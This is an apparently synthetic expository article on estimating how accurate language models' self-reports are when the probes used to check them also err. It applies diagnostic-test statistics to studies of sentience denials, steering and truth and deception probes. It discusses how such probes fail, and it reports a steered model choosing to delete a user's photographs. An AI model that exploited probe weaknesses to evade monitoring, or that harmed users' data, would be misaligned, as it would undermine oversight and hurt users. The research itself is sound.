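# Estimating the accuracy of language models' self-reports when the probes used to check them also make errors

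## Self-reports, probes and the state both are meant to measure

A self-report is a language model's answer to a question about itself, such as how confident it is, how it feels, or whether something in its processing has changed. A self-report alone does not show whether it is right, so researchers often compare it with the output of a probe, a small statistical classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input. Probes also make errors, so this comparison does not directly measure the self-report's accuracy. Medicine has long had the same problem, because a new diagnostic test often has to be compared with an older one that also misclassifies some patients.

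*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) describes an experiment in which self-reports and a probe disagreed almost completely. Ferrara steered the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct while it read a neutral task and wrote its answer, by adding to its internal activations a vector that earlier researchers had derived from descriptions of pain. In a new turn, Ferrara asked the model whether anything had changed and offered five categories: pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, or nothing. The model answered that nothing had changed in all 17,640 reports, which also covered other vectors, several strengths and control runs with no vector. A probe on the activations just before the report distinguished pain runs from sadness runs with a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on the two classes) of 99.6% to 100%.

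Ferrara reports two further results that favour the probe over the self-report. In 80% of trials under the pain vector, the same model chose to delete a user's photographs rather than switch on a desk lamp, compared with 29% under the sadness vector. After some extra training, the model also reported the vector correctly on nearly every task it had not seen before. The information was therefore present in the model, affected its behaviour and could reach its reports. Most comparisons provide much less evidence about which measure is right, because nobody has deliberately induced the state.

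### How researchers fit a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers (64 in Qwen2.5-32B). After each layer, every token has a list of several thousand numbers, called the model's activations. Each layer takes this list as input and adds to its numbers, and the running list is called the residual stream.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers. To find the weights, researchers need examples of both kinds. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, used yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises, and recorded the activations at the last token of each question. One of their probes is a logistic regression:

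p = σ(α + β · a)

Here *a* is the list of activations, β the list of weights, α a constant, and σ a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The fitting procedure picks α and β so that p is high for questions whose answer is "Yes" and low for the rest. Another of their probes is simpler. It takes the average activation over the "Yes" questions minus the average over the "No" questions, and its score depends on how far a new activation lies along the resulting direction. For both probes, Kaiser and Enderby held out a fifth of the questions and chose the layer at which the probe did best on those held-out questions.

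There are no known correct labels for a model's feelings, so researchers use instructions to create contrasting examples. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had models answer 20 to 24 neutral questions under two opposing instructions, such as to be happy and to be sad. They then took the difference between the average activations under each instruction, scaled by how much the activations varied. The labels record which instruction the model received, so the fitting cannot establish whether the model was in a happy state or only writing in a happy manner.

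Researchers first used probes on properties that are easier to check. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether they could recover features such as syntactic category or sentence length from a layer's activations. Anyone can check a probe for sentence length by counting the words.

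### How researchers ask the model

Self-reports come in several formats, and the choice of format affects the measurement. The simplest is a yes-or-no question. Kaiser and Enderby recorded the probability that the model gives to "Yes" as its next token, rather than a single answer. Ferrara used a forced choice among categories, together with ratings of intensity and confidence. Other studies ask for a number and record the digit the model produces.

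Martorell and Bianchi asked for a rating from 0 to 9 and computed its expected value from the probabilities of the ten digit tokens. They rescaled these probabilities to sum to one, multiplied each digit by its probability, and added the results. A model that puts half its probability on 6 and half on 8 gets a rating of 7. The expected value gives finer resolution than a single sampled digit because a shift from 50% to 60% on the digit 8 changes the expected value, while the sampled digit might well stay the same.

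Wording can matter far more than format. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) asked a related Qwen model whether a concept had been injected into its activations earlier in the conversation. When the prompt contained only the question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Adding a document on how a model might access its earlier states raised these probabilities to 0.8% and 39.9%, with the same injection. A model's self-report therefore depends on the prompt, and any error rate applies only to the prompt under which it was measured.

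### The table that nobody sees

Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, write the medical problem with one yes-or-no variable for the hidden condition and one for each test. The same notation fits a language model. Let S be 1 if the target state is present in a trial and 0 if it is absent. Let R be 1 if the self-report is positive, and P be 1 if the probe is positive. A rating or a probe score becomes a 0 or a 1 once the researcher picks a cut-off. Five quantities then matter:

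- the prevalence, π = Pr(S = 1);
- the sensitivity of the report, Se(R) = Pr(R = 1 | S = 1), and its specificity, Sp(R) = Pr(R = 0 | S = 0);
- the sensitivity and specificity of the probe, Se(P) and Sp(P), with P in place of R.

The vertical bar means "given that". Sensitivity is the probability of a positive result when the state is present, and specificity is the probability of a negative result when it is absent. Ferrara's untrained model answered "nothing" every time, so it had perfect specificity but zero sensitivity.

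Suppose an experimenter runs 1,000 trials and gets these counts (the numbers are invented):

| | P = 1 | P = 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1 | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| R = 0 | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Report and probe agree in 860 trials, or 86%. If the experimenter treats the probe as the truth, the report has a sensitivity of 180/300, or 60%, and a specificity of 680/700, or 97%. But each of the four counts mixes trials in which the state was present with trials in which it was absent. Here is one way they might divide:

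| Report and probe | State present (S = 1) | State absent (S = 0) | What the experimenter sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1, P = 1 | 120 | 60 | 180 |
| R = 1, P = 0 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| R = 0, P = 1 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| R = 0, P = 0 | 105 | 575 | 680 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Only the last column is observable. With the trials divided this way, the report's true sensitivity is 135/300, or 45%, and its specificity is 635/700, or 91%. Comparing the report with the probe made it look more accurate than it is, because the two often make the same errors. Both miss the state in 105 trials where it is present, and both indicate it in 60 trials where it is absent.

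The same four counts are also compatible with a perfect report. If the state is present in exactly the 200 trials in which R = 1, the report makes no errors, and the probe has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%. The report then looks mediocre only because it is compared with a probe that makes errors. The observed table can't be used to distinguish these two situations, because its four counts add up to a known total and so supply only three free numbers, whereas the table split by S needs seven.

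Much turns on whether the errors go together. Subtil and colleagues express this with a covariance term, which for trials with the state present gives

Pr(R = 1, P = 1 | S = 1) = Se(R) × Se(P) + c

If c is zero, and so is its counterpart for trials with the state absent, the measures are conditionally independent, meaning that once S is fixed, an error by one doesn't help predict an error by the other. In the invented example, independence would give 0.45 × 0.60 × 300 = 81 trials in which the state is present and both measures are positive. There are 120, so c is positive. Subtil and colleagues note that positive dependence is plausible for medical tests with a similar biological basis. A report and a probe could easily have the same problem, because both derive from one network's activations.

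### Agreement, accuracy and cause

Three questions about a self-report are easy to confuse: whether it agrees with the probe, whether it matches the state, and whether the state causes it. The tables above separate agreement from accuracy, but even a complete table of R, P and S would not show what caused the report.

Lindsey (2026) notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, because it was trained to produce that sentence and not because it examined anything. Lindsey therefore asks for both accuracy and "grounding", which means that the description would have been different if the state had been different. A report can also be affected by the state and still be inaccurate. In the bare-question condition of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, injection raised the probability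 of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. Even if the state did cause that small rise, a report with such low sensitivity is useless as a measurement.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model through a causal process that links that state or mechanism to the report. They apply this definition to two cases. In the first, Google's Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which supposedly included reading the poem aloud several times. They reject this description as an imitation of what human writers say. In the second, Gemini used the style of its recent answers to judge whether its sampling temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is, was high or low. They accept this as a minimal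 example of introspection where the judgement was correct.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this is too broad. Suppose someone takes a sleeper's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The sleeper can then correctly report a fever, and the fever is part of the cause of the report, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer too. The sleeper lacks privileged access, which for a model means having information about its state that is unavailable to an outsider who sees only the input and the text. Song and colleagues make this precise by requiring that the model use a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They also ran the temperature task on four models. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always reported a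 high sampling temperature, whatever the real setting was, and they judged their own temperature no better than other models judged it.

Privileged access doesn't matter for measuring a report's error rates, because a correct answer is correct however the model reached it. But it does matter for what the report adds. If a model works out its state from the visible text, a simpler system reading that text would do as well, and the report will be wrong exactly where the text is misleading. Ferrara's experiment controlled for this by showing the model its own altered answer with the vector switched off everywhere. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, add that privileged access is still not enough for introspection in a strong sense. A model uses its hidden states to classify the sentiment of a sentence, but nobody calls that introspection.

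### Why a probe can be wrong

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may be something that only correlates with the target. *Position* (2026), a position paper on research into deceptive and other human-like misbehaviour in models, warns that deception probes may respond to high-stakes vocabulary, villainous personas or role-play. Truth probes have the same weakness, since true statements also tend to be likely ones. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) presents datasets that separate truth from its correlates. In one, truth conflicts with likelihood, in another with the beliefs of the character the model is playing, and in another with obedience to instructions. A probe that has learned a correlate instead of the target will look excellent until it is tested on cases where the two differ. A probe's sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on the cases used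 to measure them and may not carry over to new ones.

Sometimes the probe picks up a related concept. Ferrara checked whether the pain direction reflected the model's own situation or just the topic of pain. In Qwen2.5-32B, a direction built from sentences about other people's pain had a cosine of 0.63 with the original, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. First-person pain registered about twice as strongly as third-person pain, so the direction did not reflect the topic alone. But in the later layers, threats and insults aimed at a coworker or at the user mostly registered more strongly than the same words aimed at the model. A high reading in those layers could therefore mean that somebody is being hurt, whereas the self-report question is about the model's own state.

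Activations can also contain information that the model makes little use of. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke the model's activations into thousands of features. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's True-or-False answer was to them. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only 11% to 14%. Removing features in the overlap flipped the answer on 13% to 27% of statements, compared with 6% for the same number of features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe, and 1% for the same number of random features. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives a starker example from small models trained on bracket sequences. A probe could recover how deeply a bracket was nested, but removing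 that information had almost no effect on task performance.

Whether this last kind of case is an error depends on how S is defined. The probe is right if S means only that the information is present somewhere in the activations. But if S means a state that affects the model's computation, the probe can be positive when S is absent, and a self-report of "no" may be correct. The definition also has to specify a time, because a state may be present while the model writes its answer and gone by the time it responds to a question about it. If researchers leave S vague, they can blame any disagreement on whichever measure they trust less.

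In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) points out that a probe is itself an interpretation of a hidden state, calibrated from data, and that for some states no objective signal exists to calibrate it against. Geiping contrasts these with states that researchers can look up. Some models route each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and the program that runs the model can record which ones. Researchers can therefore observe S for a question about routing and score the report without a probe, but they can't do this for pain, belief or wellbeing.

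### What medicine does without a perfect reference

In medicine, doctors score a new test against a reference standard, which is called a gold standard if it never errs. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews 209 articles on what to do when there is no gold standard, or when only some patients receive it. It groups the methods by the information the researcher still has.

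If a gold standard exists but only some patients get it, perhaps because it is expensive or invasive, statisticians can fill in the missing results or adjust for them. This is by far the largest group, with 51 methods. The closest equivalent for language models is a set of trials in which the experimenter knows the model's state in only some cases. If the reference is imperfect but its sensitivity and specificity are known from elsewhere, seven methods adjust the new test's accuracy estimates by algebra or put bounds on them. Using these methods with a probe requires error rates that still hold for the question being studied.

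Where neither is available, researchers can use several imperfect tests. A composite reference standard combines them by a fixed rule, such as counting a patient as ill if either of two tests is positive. A panel of experts can decide each case. Discrepancy analysis sends the cases on which two tests disagree to another test. The reviewers report that it is usually discouraged because its estimates are biased. They may be biased partly because cases on which the tests agree are not retested, and in the invented table 165 errors lie in cells where report and probe agree. Latent class analysis treats the true state as unobserved and estimates every test's error rates together from the pattern of results.

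The remaining group includes studies of agreement, which measure how often two tests give the same result but do not establish which one is right. A comparison of self-reports with one probe whose error rates are unknown is a study of agreement, no matter how often the two agree.

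## Denials of sentience checked with truth classifiers

Many language models deny being sentient when asked, and Kaiser and Enderby tested whether these denials are truthful. By sentience they mean, roughly, consciousness together with the capacity to feel good or bad. Nobody can observe whether a model is sentient, so they studied whether it believes it is, which they consider testable. The target state S is therefore a belief, and S is 1 if the model internally represents the claim that it is sentient as true. The self-report R is the model's answer to a question about its sentience. P is the output of a classifier that uses the model's activations to predict which answer the model takes to be true.

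A model would be lying if S = 1 and R = 0. If both are 0, the model is truthful but may be mistaken, since a sentient model could sincerely believe that it isn't sentient. Kaiser and Enderby accept this, and point out that people's introspection is often poor too and that questions about sentience may be malformed. Their study is about what models believe and leaves open whether any model is sentient.

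### The questions and the classifiers

Kaiser and Enderby wrote 51 yes-or-no questions that don't presuppose any particular sense, such as "Is it true that there is something it is like to be you?" They asked each question and its negation about "you", large language models in general and humans. Further sets covered emotions and senses such as sight and touch. They tested three models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, three from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. All eight are open-weight, and they range from 0.6 billion to 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

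Kaiser and Enderby checked the answers with three classifiers: the logistic regression described earlier, their simpler mass-mean probe (based on a difference between averages), and TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). Affirmative and negated sentences can occupy different regions of activation space, so TTPD finds one direction for truth and another for the presence of a negation, then runs a small logistic regression on an activation's position along both.

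The training questions have the same form as the sentience questions, but their answers are known. For example, a language model can process sequences of variable length and cannot secrete digital pheromones. Kaiser and Enderby dropped every question for which the model assigned a probability below 0.5 to the correct answer, so that the classifiers would learn only from questions the model could answer correctly.

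Kaiser and Enderby kept only questions that the model answered correctly, so a classifier could score perfectly on them by predicting the model's next word. They took two precautions against this. First, they made two extra copies of each question and changed the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes the user's question, to tell the model always to answer "Yes" in one copy and always "No" in the other. The models obeyed. About half the questions have the answer "Yes", so a classifier that only predicted the model's output would be right on the ordinary copy and on half of each forced copy, or two thirds of the time overall. Second, they added 100 questions about knowledge that training gives a model reason to deny having, such as how to synthesise illicit drugs, and assumed that the true answer to each was "Yes".

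### What the models answered and what the classifiers read

The table gives the average probability of "Yes" over the 51 questions, first from the model and then from the logistic classifier, with the models' optional step-by-step reasoning switched off.

| Model and subject | "Is X sentient?": model | Classifier | "Is X not sentient?": model | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B on humans | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
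| Qwen3-32B on language models | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B on itself | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-70B on itself | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| GPT-OSS-20B on itself | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

All three models attribute sentience to humans and mostly deny it of themselves, and the classifier's readings mostly match their answers. Larger Qwen models deny their own sentience more firmly. With reasoning switched on, the probability of "Yes" falls from about 0.59 in the smallest model to 0.05 in the 32-billion-parameter model, and the classifier's reading also falls. The smallest Llama model also denies being sentient, but it assigns a probability of only about 0.30 to the claim that humans are sentient, which suggests that it doesn't understand the questions.

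A question and its negation can't both have the answer "No", so the two probabilities should add up to 1 for a consistent belief. For questions to Qwen3-32B about itself, the classifier's probabilities add up to 0.72. The classifier must therefore be wrong or undecided on some of these questions, regardless of S.

The three classifiers also disagree. Under the ordinary prompt, mass-mean and TTPD give an average below 0.5 to the claim that Qwen3-32B is *not* sentient, which alone might suggest that its denials hide a different belief. But when Kaiser and Enderby asked the sentience questions under the forced "Yes" prompt, the mass-mean reading for the model's own sentience rose from about 0.15 to 0.79, while the logistic reading stayed below 0.25. An instruction to say "Yes" presumably doesn't change what a model believes about itself, so the mass-mean classifier seems to follow the output.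 Kaiser and Enderby rely on the logistic classifier for this reason, and because mass-mean and TTPD were less accurate on held-out questions with known answers.

Even so, someone who had fitted only a mass-mean probe would have had a plausible instrument that gave a different reading. The study shows that R closely matches one P. How much we can infer about R's accuracy from that match depends on P's error rates, and we can calculate their effect exactly.

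### How a faulty reference changes a score

Suppose that a researcher scores a self-report against a probe and treats the probe as the truth. The apparent sensitivity of the report is then the share of probe-positive trials in which the report is positive too. Some of those trials are real cases that the probe caught, and the rest are false alarms:

Pr(P = 1) = π × Se(P) + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp(P))

If report and probe err independently once S is fixed, the trials in which both are positive make up this share of the total:

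Pr(R = 1, P = 1) = π × Se(R) × Se(P) + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp(R)) × (1 − Sp(P))

Dividing the second expression by the first gives the apparent sensitivity. The same method gives the apparent specificity from the trials in which both are negative.

Take an invented example in which the state is present in 20% of trials, the report has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90, and the probe has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. In 1,000 trials the expected counts are:

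| | State present | State absent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1, P = 1 | 144 | 8 | 152 |
| R = 1, P = 0 | 36 | 72 | 108 |
| R = 0, P = 1 | 16 | 72 | 88 |
| R = 0, P = 0 | 4 | 648 | 652 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The probe is positive in 240 trials, and the report is also positive in 152 of them, so the report's apparent sensitivity is 152/240, or 0.63. Its apparent specificity is 652/760, or 0.86. The report appears to miss more than a third of cases, although it actually detects 90% of them. Of the 88 apparent misses, 72 are trials in which the state was absent, the probe gave a false alarm and the report was correct.

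Subtil and colleagues derive the size of the distortion in general. In the notation used here, the apparent sensitivity differs from the true one by

−(1 − π) × (1 − Sp(P)) × (Se(R) + Sp(R) − 1) / Pr(P = 1)

Under conditional independence, an imperfect probe can lower the apparent sensitivity of a report that does better than chance, but it can't raise it. The loss disappears if the probe has perfect specificity, whatever its sensitivity, and grows as the state becomes rarer. With a prevalence of 5% instead of 20% and the same error rates, the report's apparent sensitivity would be 0.34. The loss in the report's apparent specificity depends on the probe's sensitivity and is greatest when the state is common.

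Errors that the two measures share raise the apparent sensitivity and specificity instead. Subtil and colleagues account for this by adding the average covariance between the two measures' errors, divided by Pr(P = 1) for sensitivity and by Pr(P = 0) for specificity. In the example, a covariance of 0.05 in both groups of trials would raise apparent sensitivity from 0.63 to 0.84 and apparent specificity from 0.86 to 0.92. A close match like the one between Qwen3-32B and the logistic classifier could therefore occur because both measures are accurate or because they make the same mistakes.

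### Correcting for a probe with known error rates

If the probe's sensitivity and specificity are known, we can use them to correct the measured accuracy of the self-reports for the probe's errors. Gart and Buck published such a correction in 1966, and Staquet and colleagues published another in 1981. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) show in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* that the two corrections are equivalent.

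The derivation needs only the observed counts. The report is positive in 260 trials. Suppose that the state is really present in x of these and absent in the other 260 − x. Under conditional independence, the probe misses a share 1 − Se(P) of the x real cases and is correctly negative on a share Sp(P) of the rest. The table has 108 trials with a positive report and a negative probe, so

x × (1 − Se(P)) + (260 − x) × Sp(P) = 108

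which rearranges to

x = (260 × Sp(P) − 108) / (Se(P) + Sp(P) − 1)

With the true error rates this gives x = 126/0.70 = 180. The same reasoning applied to all 1,000 trials, of which 760 are probe-negative, gives the number in which the state is present: (1,000 × Sp(P) − 760)/0.70 = 140/0.70 = 200. The corrected sensitivity is 180/200, or 0.90, as it should be. In general,

Se(R) = [Sp(P) × Pr(R = 1) − Pr(R = 1, P = 0)] / [Sp(P) − Pr(P = 0)]

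The probe's sensitivity has cancelled out. The matching formula for the report's specificity uses only the probe's sensitivity:

Sp(R) = [Se(P) × Pr(R = 0) − Pr(R = 0, P = 1)] / [Se(P) − Pr(P = 1)]

which gives 0.504/0.56, again 0.90.

The correction is exact here because the example supplies the probe's true error rates. If the researcher instead assumed a specificity of 0.95 for the same 1,000 trials, the corrected sensitivity would be 139/190, or 0.73. Assuming 0.85 would give 113/90, or 1.26, which is impossible because sensitivity cannot exceed 1. Any assumed specificity below about 0.88 gives an impossible result.

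The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on the probe's assumed specificity because its denominator is that specificity minus the observed share of negative probe results. Here the denominator is 0.90 − 0.76 = 0.14, so changing the assumed specificity by 0.05 changes the denominator by more than a third. If a researcher estimated the specificity from 100 questions whose true answer is "No", the standard error would be 0.03 and the usual 95% interval would run from about 0.84 to 0.96. Across that interval, the corrected sensitivity would range from 0.71 to values above 1. The corrected specificity is steadier in this example because the state is usually absent. Assuming a probe sensitivity of 0.70 or 0.90 instead of 0.80 changes the corrected specificity only to 0.93 or 0.88, respectively.

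Medical studies have run into the same trouble. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, rederives the correction in full and works an example with 110 patients, in which a test appears to have a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.80. If the reference standard has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, the corrected values are 0.91 and 0.86. If those two figures are 0.75 and 0.90, the corrected values are 0.85 and 1.00. (The formula in fact gives 1.015 for the last figure, which is already just beyond the possible.)

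Umemneku Chikere and colleagues applied the correction to published patient data. It raised the estimated sensitivity of a cell test for precancerous changes from 0.65 to 0.89, assuming that the reference biopsy had a sensitivity of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.91. For two fluorescence devices that detect tooth decay, it gave impossible sensitivities of 1.04 and 1.09. Visual inspection, the reference test for these devices, found an earlier stage of decay in 92% of teeth. The correction raised that prevalence to an impossible 120% and lowered one device's specificity from 0.81 to 0.04. In their simulations, the method did well when the two tests' errors were conditionally independent, except when the condition was very rare or very common. It failed when the errors were clearly correlated.

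An impossible result shows that something is wrong, though in a small study it may be only sampling error. The result of 0.73 in the invented example is just as wrong but looks plausible.

### Whether the error rates carry over

The correction needs the probe's error rates on the questions under study. These rates are not available for sentience, because nobody has a set of sentience questions for which the model's belief is known. The only option is to measure the rates on other questions and assume that they also apply to questions about sentience. Epidemiologists call this assumption transportability. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* says that the lack of suitable information about sensitivity and specificity is perhaps the largest barrier to such corrections. *Regularized Bayesian transfer learning for population-level etiological distributions* states the assumption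 for a classifier, which is that its error rates must be the same on labelled and unlabelled cases.

In medicine, a test's accuracy for the same disease can vary with the patients tested. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, report that a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rarer. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, a study of tissue examination for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, notes that sensitivity depends on how severe the disease is in those patients. Kaiser and Enderby's filter has a similar effect because it removes the questions on which a model is wrong or unsure. The held-out accuracy therefore applies to clear cases, and a model's view of its own sentience may not be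 clear.

Missed beliefs are the error that matters most for the conclusion that the denials are sincere. The logistic classifier's readings are mostly close to 0 or 1, so its average of 0.07 for Qwen3-32B means it reads "Yes" on roughly 7% of the questions. If it never gives false alarms and catches 90% of real beliefs, the model believes the answer is "Yes" on about 8% of the questions. If it catches only 10%, the same average implies 70%. The low average is evidence of sincere denial only to the extent that the classifier would have detected a belief in sentience.

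Kaiser and Enderby have some evidence that their classifier works on questions about sentience. It reads "Yes" almost every time for human sentience, so it can handle the vocabulary. But the model also answers "Yes" to those questions, so this check can't show whether the classifier is tracking the model's belief or its output. When they instead trained the classifier on general-knowledge questions adapted from earlier studies, such as questions about animals and the locations of cities, the reading for Qwen3-32B's own sentience was 0.06, almost unchanged.

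The forced prompts show that the logistic classifier isn't just predicting the next word, but it could still be detecting the answer that the model would have given without the instruction. The filter kept only training questions on which this default answer is correct, so the training data can't distinguish a classifier that detects beliefs from one that detects default answers. Beliefs and default answers could differ on sentience questions, where a classifier of default answers would return "No" whatever the model believed. In that case the probe wouldn't be an independent check on the report.

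Kaiser and Enderby addressed this directly with a test on another 100 questions about knowledge that models have reason to deny, this time on cybersecurity, fraud and social engineering. They kept the questions on which the model denied having the knowledge, and the logistic classifier gave probabilities close to 1 that the true answer was "Yes". It did so again on a narrower set, in which the model said that language models in general have the knowledge but that it does not. The default answer to those questions is "No", but the classifier's output was "Yes", as it should be for a classifier of beliefs. Mass-mean and TTPD failed this test.

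The test on questions about forbidden knowledge is the study's best evidence that the classifier can catch a false denial. But the assumed answer to every such question, in training and in testing, is that the model has the knowledge, so a classifier could pass by learning that questions about forbidden knowledge get a "Yes". To rule this out, Kaiser and Enderby would need to show that the classifier reads "No" on forbidden topics where the model truthfully denies knowing something. It is also unclear how much the training questions of this type contributed. The filter, as described, doesn't exempt them, so any question the model answered with a denial would have been counted as wrong and dropped.

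On questions about the senses, the models' self-reports and the classifier were sometimes wrong in the same direction. Llama-3.1-70B, which can neither hear nor touch anything, gave an average of 0.58 to having such senses, and the classifier gave 0.54. The written reasoning of the Qwen and GPT-OSS models suggests that this may happen because models take "you" to mean the user, as these models often did. In one case, Qwen3-32B decided that the user could hear rhythm in music and answered "Yes", and the classifier gave a probability of 1.00. The classifier may well have correctly detected what the model believed about the user, rather than about itself.

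Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive, which they would need to settle such questions. Where labels do exist, classifiers generalize unevenly. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that generalization depends on the layer, and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds that it can fail for lies told to please the user. Kaiser and Enderby read the activations at the last token of the question. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) found almost no trace of uninstructed deception at that position in Llama-3.1-70B, though Luikham's probes tested for deception rather than belief.

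### When researchers suppress deception features

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, got results that seem to conflict with those of Kaiser and Enderby. They told seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models to keep their attention on the act of focusing, then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. The models described an experience in 66% to 100% of trials. Under three control prompts, six of the seven almost never described one. The exception, Claude 4 Opus, described one in every trial even when asked the question with no preparation.

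Berg and colleagues then steered Llama 3.3 70B with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into thousands of more interpretable directions. They chose features related to deception and role-play and asked the model, after the same focusing exercise, whether it was conscious. It answered yes in 96% of trials when they suppressed these features and in 16% when they amplified them. If the model were role-playing when it answered yes, one would expect suppressing the features to make that answer less common. They write that the result, taken at face value, implies that the models may be role-playing their denials.

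To test whether the features relate to honesty in general, the researchers ran the same steering on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model answered 44% of the questions truthfully with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified. Both results come from steering the model, so they don't show that suppression makes it more truthful than it is without steering.

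Kaiser and Enderby reply that they tested whether a model's denial is truthful, whereas Berg and colleagues tested whether steering makes the model more likely to affirm sentience. Suppressing the features may cause the model to believe that it is sentient, rather than stop it from lying about it. So a change in R under steering doesn't show what S was beforehand.

One of Berg and colleagues' own controls supports this reply. Without the focusing exercise, suppression produced no claims of experience in 20 trials of each control prompt. They present this as evidence that suppression doesn't simply undo the training that makes models deny consciousness. But if ordinary denials were lies and suppression stopped the lying, some claims of experience should have appeared in these trials. Kaiser and Enderby's main questions are also asked without the exercise, so they are closest to these controls.

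Affirmations could also be insincere in a way the deception features don't detect. Berg and colleagues note that a model might reproduce human self-descriptions from its training text without representing this as role-play. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) holds that this does happen, and that the deception features aren't engaged because the model isn't performing. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a survey of 115 models, treats denials as a product of training. This doesn't settle whether denials are sincere, since training may have changed what a model believes as well as what it says.

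Kaiser and Enderby also tried the focusing exercise on their own models. Qwen3-32B's average probability of "Yes" about its own sentience rose from 0.05 to 0.31, mainly because it now answered "Yes" to a few questions, such as whether it can attend to its own mental states. The logistic classifier's reading fell from 0.11 to 0.05. But its readings after the exercise are poor evidence about what the model believed, including whether the new affirmations were sincere, because the exercise had evidently changed the classifier's error rates. The classifier gave only 0.03 to the negated questions, so its output was "No" for both the claim that the model is sentient and the claim that it isn't. On human sentience, where the answer is known, its reading fell from 0.97 to 0.65.

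Kaiser and Enderby suggest combining the two approaches by using the classifier to read the model's beliefs while steering it. If the classifier's output was "Yes" before steering began, the denial would look like a lie. A change from "No" to "Yes" would suggest that steering had altered the belief. But steering changes the same activations that the classifier takes as input, so it could change the output without changing any belief. Researchers could measure the classifier's error rate under the same steering by asking the model questions with known answers.

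## Truth and deception probes scored where the answer is known

Researchers can measure a probe's error rates directly if they already know what the model believes. Most studies of this kind test for lies, meaning statements the model believes are false. In this section, S is therefore 1 if the model's answer contradicts its belief and 0 if it doesn't.

### Eliciting the belief before applying pressure

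In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) scored a probe and a self-report against the same label. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, and asked each model each question ten times in a neutral setting. They kept a question only if the model chose the same letter every time, and treated that letter as its belief. Then they asked again with a hint, presented as an answer key, that pointed to a different letter. They sampled each hinted question up to 16 times to get one answer in which the model chose the hinted letter, labelled a lie, and one in which it kept its original letter, labelled honest. They excluded answers that mentioned the key, so that the visible text wouldn't reveal the label. This left 197 to 601 questions per model.

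For the self-report, they asked the model "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" and compared its probabilities for "No" (an admission) and "Yes" (a denial). Their strongest probes take activations from six layers and many tokens. The one in the table below is a small transformer that they trained on more than 150,000 conversations. In nearly all of these, the conversation or common knowledge shows whether the assistant's statement is false, so the probe had little training on lies that only the model could know about.

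They compared the two measures by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Model | AUROC of probe and self-report | Probe at a preset cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion parameters | Probe ahead | Many false alarms |
| Qwen3.5, 9 to 397 billion | Both near 1 | Catches 53–97% of lies, with 0–7% false alarms |
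| Nemotron-3 Nano | Probe ahead | Many false alarms |
| Nemotron-3 Super | Probe ahead | Catches 53–97% of lies, with 0–7% false alarms |
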